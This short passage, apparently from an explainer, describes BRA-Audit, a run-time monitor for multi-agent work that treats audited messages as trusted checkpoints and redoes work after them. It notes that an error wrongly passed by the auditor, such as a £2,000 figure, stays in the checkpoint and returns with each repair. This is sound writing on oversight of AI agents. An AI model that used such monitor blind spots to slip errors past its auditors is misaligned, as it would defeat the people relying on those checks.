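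Checks during the run can reduce this work. BRA-Audit, the monitor that Wang and colleagues designed, treats each message that passes an audit as a trusted point. When a later audit finds a problem, the agents redo only the work after the last trusted point on each branch, and the auditor checks it again. But if the auditor wrongly passed the £2,000, the trusted point would contain the error, and every repair that started from it would bring the error back.
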